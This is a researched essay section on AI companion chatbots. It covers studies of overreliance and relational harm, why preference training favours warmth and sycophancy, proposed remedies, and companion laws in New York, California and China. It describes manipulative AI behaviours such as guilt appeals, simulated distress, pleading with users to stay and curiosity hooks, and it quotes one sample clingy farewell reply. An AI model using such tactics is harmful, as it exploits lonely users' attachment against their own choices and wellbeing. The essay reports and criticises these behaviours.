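Experiments can isolate a behaviour, but they rarely last long enough for serious harm to develop, so researchers have also looked for harm in records of ordinary use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, examined 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika and identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by the AI. They also distinguished whether the AI committed, instigated, facilitated or enabled the harm. An AI could be an enabler by flattering the user or playing along, even if it never suggests anything harmful itself.

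*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer taxonomy of user behaviour, separates emotional overreliance from relational harm. Overreliance means turning to an AI in a way that is becoming compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Relational harm is a bad outcome, such as distress or withdrawal from other people. The distinction lets researchers ask how often the two occur together, instead of assuming that every intense user is harmed.

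They applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 12 (10.5%) showed signs of harm. No single behaviour was reliably associated with harm. Combinations mattered more, such as when someone kept seeking reassurance, deferred to the AI's judgment and had few other people to turn to.

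We can't tell from these figures how common overreliance is among users, because people who donate their chats are unusual and the label covers some fairly mild behaviour. Harm away from the screen, such as a neglected marriage, would appear in the chats only if the user mentioned it. Nguyen and colleagues classified the user's side of the conversation, so they also can't say which AI behaviours came before the warning signs.

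*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is reading court documents to learn how relationships with general-purpose chatbots escalated. The team is also developing conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which would let researchers vary an AI's behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could learn from these conversations that a chatbot starts pleading with users to stay after a hundred messages, but not whether a lonely person would stay, because a simulated user's attachment would only imitate what people have written about theirs.

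### Why training favours these behaviours

Training can push a chatbot towards making people dependent even if nobody intends it. Developers commonly show people alternative replies to a message, record which they prefer and train the model to produce more replies of that kind. People judge the replies on one short exchange, and are rarely asked what they think a month later.

Kirk and colleagues' results show how misleading a first-day test can be. A developer who tested their chatbots on the first day would have found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, almost three times the advantage that remained after twenty sessions. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the advantage would have vanished about two weeks later. The first-day test would also have missed the separation distress that went with warmth.

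In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Companion companies also have a financial motive to keep people using their products, because longer use helps them earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising.

Users only partly correct this by rejecting manipulative companions, because they tolerate some of the harmful behaviours. They liked the warmest version less than the moderately warm one, and the idea of a chatbot that grabs their arm made them want to quit the app. But moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and "one more thing" delayed people the longest without making them more likely to want to quit. A company that removed everything its users complained about would therefore still keep both behaviours.

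Models on the market may already be moving in this direction. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own chatbot at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway between its usual manner and the setting that produced the most attachment. Another model scored single replies to test prompts, and the trend doesn't show that preference training was the cause. Some companies also deliberately make their assistants friendlier because customers like them that way on the first day.

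## AI behaviours and rules that reduce unhealthy attachment

Companies can adjust how clingy a chatbot is, and some now say they are making theirs less so. Legislators in the United States and China have also begun to require changes. Most of the proposed remedies are cheap and seem sensible, but few researchers have tested them on the people they are meant to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI and mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies. The case for each remedy therefore rests partly on indirect evidence, some of it from online games.

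### A warm manner that asks for less

De Freitas thinks attachment can do people good, so he doesn't want to prevent it. He would keep a companion's steady availability, validation and empathy, but remove appeals to guilt, simulated distress and abrupt updates. A chatbot built this way could tell users that their day sounds awful, but it wouldn't claim to have missed them.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this some support. Warm versions had no discernible benefit for people's psychosocial health, so users may lose little of lasting value if a chatbot seeks a relationship less. They also moved people about 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, one of the largest effects in the trial. But Kirk and colleagues did not test the design De Freitas recommends, a chatbot that is kind and makes no claims about itself.

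Efforts to reduce attachment can go too far. The trial's coldest version and GPT-5 both upset some users, and people who find a chatbot cold may move to an app with fewer safeguards. Kirk and colleagues mention that several companies now let users choose between a friendly and a professional tone, but a lonely user will presumably pick the friendly one.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, takes a position similar to De Freitas's. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage a reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Whether users would endorse their reliance is a good test because it separates contented users from those who have tried to stop and failed. Vera would probably endorse her relationship with Teddy, her customised Claude.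 But Claude has to guess what a user would think on reflection, and someone who is enjoying a conversation has little reason to bring up their doubts.

### Accepting a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the chatbot can simply say goodbye back. Flourish, the wellness app in De Freitas's farewell study, avoids manipulative replies, so a company can evidently operate without them.

We don't know whether polite goodbyes from an AI companion make users less dependent. They are justified even without much evidence of this, because the user has already decided to leave and the company would need a good reason to interfere.

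A model that has learned to keep its farewells short and cheerful could miss one important exception, a user who says "goodbye" while thinking of suicide. Role-play is a smaller difficulty. The user may have asked for a character who blocks the door, so the software needs a way to tell when the user wants to leave and not just the user's character. A button that always ends the scene would be enough.

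### Honesty about being an AI

People generally agree that a chatbot should admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks, and Anthropic's constitution requires this of Claude even when it is playing a human character. They disagree about reminders that users haven't asked for. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against constant reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises.

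Critics of mandatory reminders argue that legislators misunderstand why people get attached to chatbots. Legislators assume that users would feel less close to a chatbot if they remembered that it had no human feelings, but people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school. Since confiding makes people feel closer, a reminder could strengthen the bond.

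Reminding users that a companion isn't human could also hurt them. Some users are comforted by a companion and saddened that it isn't human, so a reminder during a bad night may make them feel more alone. Campos-Castillo raises a worse possibility, that someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

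The first part of the argument is convincing, since World of Warcraft players and Leira also became attached to things they knew had no human mind. But it shows only that knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. The knowledge could still weaken attachment a little, as Banks and Li's experiment suggests, and users' beliefs can gradually change during a month with a warm chatbot.

The two parts of the argument are also in tension. If users already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder shouldn't make them either more open or more miserable. Laestadius could plausibly reply that knowing something is different from being reminded of it while you're crying, but the paper reports no experiment that shows this. We also can't infer from a single final message how often reminders are dangerous.

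Honesty also protects people who really are mistaken. Barry spent 13 days courting Julia, and a notice might have spared him most of them. A clear statement at the start and a truthful answer whenever someone asks would protect people like Barry without interrupting anyone in distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to work out when to send reminders and when to pause them, and Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says the best wording is an open question too. A company could settle much of this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders and asking users a month later how they are.

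### Encouraging contact with other people

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discourage unhealthy attachment. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, then says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It adds that real people can surprise and challenge them, and asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier.

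OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve its models' replies in conversations involving suicide, psychosis or emotional reliance. In a test using difficult conversations suggesting emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies in this category fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model.

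These figures show that a company can change what its model says, but OpenAI didn't report measuring whether users became less dependent or contacted friends more. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so the standard for a good reply is itself unclear. Bonds develop over months, and OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards in long conversations needed strengthening. It has since reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but that figure covers suicide and self-harm, not reliance.

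It is also hard to identify the users who need help, because they are a small share of the total. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is still many people given ChatGPT's size. Suppose that 15 of 10,000 users have a problem, and that a detector catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That 1% is about 100 people, so roughly nine in ten nudges towards human company will go to people who don't need one. (These error rates are invented, but OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.) A nudge should therefore be something that a person with plenty of friends wouldn't mind receiving.

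Other people can also help watch for problems. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes letting a user choose someone to be notified when the user may need more support, and parents can already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. These notifications restore a little of the supervision that a guild provides. However, choosing a contact only helps people who have someone to name, and a teenager who knows that a parent may hear about a conversation might take it to another app.

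OpenAI's general guidance has moved in the same direction. In October 2025 the company updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to say that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The 2026 revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the document around five values. These include care, which involves attending to people's circumstances, and human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

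Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. A lonely adult who enjoys a chatbot and doesn't want to discuss their social life is a hard case, because respecting their choice and strengthening their ability to live without the chatbot may call for different replies.

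### Whether this is paternalistic

Such an adult could reasonably object that they never asked the chatbot for advice on making friends. People are allowed to prefer books or dogs to company, and novels don't include reminders to call family. The evidence of harm is also modest, and the trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on people's social health. If companions do most users no harm, it seems presumptuous to steer all users away from them.

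The objection applies much more strongly to some remedies than to others. A chatbot that accepts a goodbye, or helps people keep to a bedtime they set themselves, is following the user's own choice. Companies also can't avoid influencing their users, because they have to decide how warm the default persona is and what it says when people leave. An unrequested suggestion to see friends is more paternalistic, but a good friend might make it once. Repeating it every night to someone who has already said no is nagging. A reasonable rule would be for the chatbot to raise the idea when the user gives an opening, listen to the answer, and drop it unless something changes.

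Another complaint is that advice to talk to a friend is useless to people who have nobody, and may just remind them of that. Elizabeth Dunn suggested that these people may also gain the most from an AI companion.

For these users, a chatbot can suggest somewhere to meet people instead of assuming they already know some. Virtual worlds are one option, and Tim found VRChat a good place to start. Someone like Andrea, who finds speech and touch exhausting, might cope with a guild that communicates by text, though she might also hate it. Some people will remain alone whatever anyone suggests, because of illness, caring duties or where they live, and a company shouldn't make their companion colder to push them towards friends they can't make. For them, the sensible question is whether the companion still gives comfort and whether they can stop using it.

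### A late-night goodbye

Nadia, the imagined user who confides in a chatbot every night, has been telling it about an old quarrel with her brother. At half past one she writes that she should go to bed because she has to be up at seven. She adds that the chatbot is the only one she can talk to about the quarrel.

A worse reply would be: "Already? I was just starting to feel close to you tonight. Before you go, there's one thing about your brother I've been wanting to tell you." A better one would be: "Good night, Nadia. I'm glad you told me about it. You mentioned ringing him on Sunday, and I hope it goes well if you do."

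The worse reply presents her leaving as a loss to the chatbot, which gives her a reason to stay and look after it. It then uses the curiosity hook that kept people longest in the farewell experiments. It also encourages her to talk to the chatbot about the brother when she could be talking to him. She will probably sleep less, and next time she may expect to need an excuse to say goodbye.

The better reply is still warm and uses what the chatbot remembers. It mentions the brother only because Nadia had already thought of ringing him, and "if you do" leaves the decision to her. It doesn't ask a question, because at that hour a question would encourage her to keep chatting. OpenAI's sample reply ends with one, which would be fine in the afternoon. If Nadia had no one to ring, the reply would still work without the sentence about Sunday.

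The chatbot shouldn't reply that it is only an AI and that she should consider talking to a friend or therapist. She already knows it is an AI, and nobody she could call is awake. But if she had written that she wouldn't need to be up at seven, or at all, the chatbot should ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself and help her reach a crisis line, instead of cheerfully saying good night.

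### Reminders to take a break

ChatGPT now shows gentle reminders during long sessions, and several laws require something similar. The idea is that people lose track of time and would stop if they noticed how long they had been chatting.

The typical Character.AI user in Zhang and colleagues' survey would never see a reminder that appears after three hours, because they chatted for less than that in a whole day. Session length may also be the wrong thing to track. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Those who turned to a chatbot more often tended to say they were more dependent on it (a correlation of 0.53). Someone who opens an app forty times a day for two minutes each time would never trigger a session timer. These young adults were mostly describing handing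 over tasks, though, and people who depend on a companion for comfort may behave differently.

Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users for *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (2025) and proposed prompts that invite people to reflect on their use. A weekly question about whether the time was well spent would reach both people who use the app often and people who use it for long sessions, though they could click past it as easily as past a timer.

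World of Warcraft's designers tried to influence how long people played. In an early test version in 2004, characters that went too long without rest earned fewer of the experience points needed to reach the next level. According to Engadget's *WoW Archivist* (2014), a well-rested character earned 200% of the normal points for killing a monster, a fatigued one 50% and an exhausted one 25%. An exhausted character needed eight hours at an inn to get back to normal. Penny Arcade (2004), a gaming site, reported that "many, many people hate it". The designers soon removed the penalties and kept the bonus.

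Writers on game design often use World of Warcraft's rest system as an example of framing. Psychology of Games' *Framing and World of Warcraft's Rest System* (2010) quotes a podcast's account, in which Blizzard roughly doubled the experience required for everything and renamed the normal rate a bonus, and players happily accepted almost the same system. In Engadget's account, however, the bonus for rested characters was there from the start. In both accounts, players resented a penalty for long play but accepted a reward for time away.

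Players who accepted the rest bonus didn't necessarily play less. Rob Pardo, Blizzard's head of design, said in a 2006 talk that hardcore players stayed in the "no rest" state the whole time, according to Koster's notes in *AGC*. The bonus benefited casual players, who got "rewarded for weekend binges followed by days off". It is also useless to characters at the highest level, where the demanding raids are. Icy Veins' *Rested XP*, a players' guide updated in 2026, describes the bonus as a reward for returning to the game.

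A companion app could copy the good part by never punishing users for time away with, say, a broken streak or a greeting that sounds hurt. But if it also saved up something special for their return, it would be giving them a reason to come back, much as "one more thing" gives them a reason to stay.

### Limits by age and time

A firmer approach is to lock people out. In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

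*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined over seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after China's 2019 rule. The records came from games that used analytics software from Unity, whose tools are popular with small developers. The paper defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and rises were similar or larger in many countries without such a rule. Heavy play didn't drop after the 2021 rule either.

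Zendle and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the policy didn't work, because children borrowed adults' accounts or small companies ignored the rule. But their records didn't include anyone's age, so they couldn't separate children's play from adults'. They cite a figure from Tencent, China's largest games company, that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in 2020. If minors had the same share of heavy play in the Unity data and all of them had stopped, the 0.77% would have fallen only to about 0.72%. Heavy play varied by more than that between ordinary weeks. So the study is good evidence that the rule didn't reduce heavy gaming overall, but it could easily have missed a large effect on children.

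*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* studied adolescents directly and suggests the opposite. Teenagers in rural China spent significantly less time on phone games after the limits took effect. The paper also cites national figures showing that the share of minors who played for less than three hours a week rose from 67.76% in 2021 to 75.49% in 2022. However, gaming problems had reportedly grown during the pandemic, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Minors also tended to switch to short videos.

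Time limits may have the least effect on the people we worry about most. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticises another team's study of how heavy young gamers responded to the 2021 rule. Because limits had applied since 2019, young people who still played heavily in 2021 were already breaking the rules. Such a limit probably works better on a child who plays because the game is available than on one who is determined to play.

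In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day at first, and then to less. Under-18s would still be able to make videos and stories with characters after the ban. The company said it would check ages using its own software and an outside firm.

The gaming evidence suggests that casual users will mostly comply and that some attached ones will lie about their age or go elsewhere. Teenagers who move to an obscure app may be worse off, but those who move to a general assistant may be better off, because general assistants handled adolescents' mental health emergencies far better than companions did in a study that Virginia's JCOTS cites. Taking a companion away can also cause the grief that adults felt when theirs changed, and a few weeks of shrinking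 access gives users little chance to say goodbye. Even so, the case for limits is stronger for children than for adults, because children have less control over their impulses and a weaker claim to decide for themselves.

For adults, limits that people set for themselves look more promising, as when Kel suspended his own World of Warcraft account. A companion could let users choose a closing time while they are rested and then enforce it when they are tired. This would give some help, but only to people who want to cut down.

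### What the laws require

New York and California have laws on AI companions. China's rules on humanlike AI have been in force since 15 July 2026, and the last column shows what its internet regulator proposed in a December 2025 draft.

| | New York (since 5 November 2025) | California, SB 243 (since 1 January 2026) | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saying it is an AI** | To everyone, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continuing use | To anyone who might reasonably be misled; always to known minors, and again at least every three hours | To everyone, with extra notices on first use, on logging back in and at signs of over-reliance |
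| **Suggesting a break** | No duty | To known minors, at least every three hours | To everyone, after two hours of continuous use |
| **Letting people leave** | No duty | No duty | An easy way to leave, and no obstruction |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | A protocol for detecting and addressing it, with referral to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing such content, with referral to crisis services | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
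| **Other duties to minors** | None | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging minors into sexual conduct | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. In California, users who suffer an injury can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies there must report each year on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

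Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's criticism applies most to New York's law, which requires companies to show adults the notice every three hours, whatever the conversation is about. California's law requires scheduled interruptions only for known minors, which fits the evidence better. The Chinese draft goes furthest. It would forbid companies to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and would require them to assess users' emotions and dependence and to step in. This comes closest to addressing the problem, but companies would have to monitor the feelings of everyone who confides in their AI companions. Companies may also close their services rather than comply, as several Chinese companies did in July.

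The American laws mostly require notices, which are easy for a regulator to check. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. A companion that makes an adult feel guilty for leaving can therefore comply with both states' companion laws, as long as it gives the required notices and has a suicide protocol.
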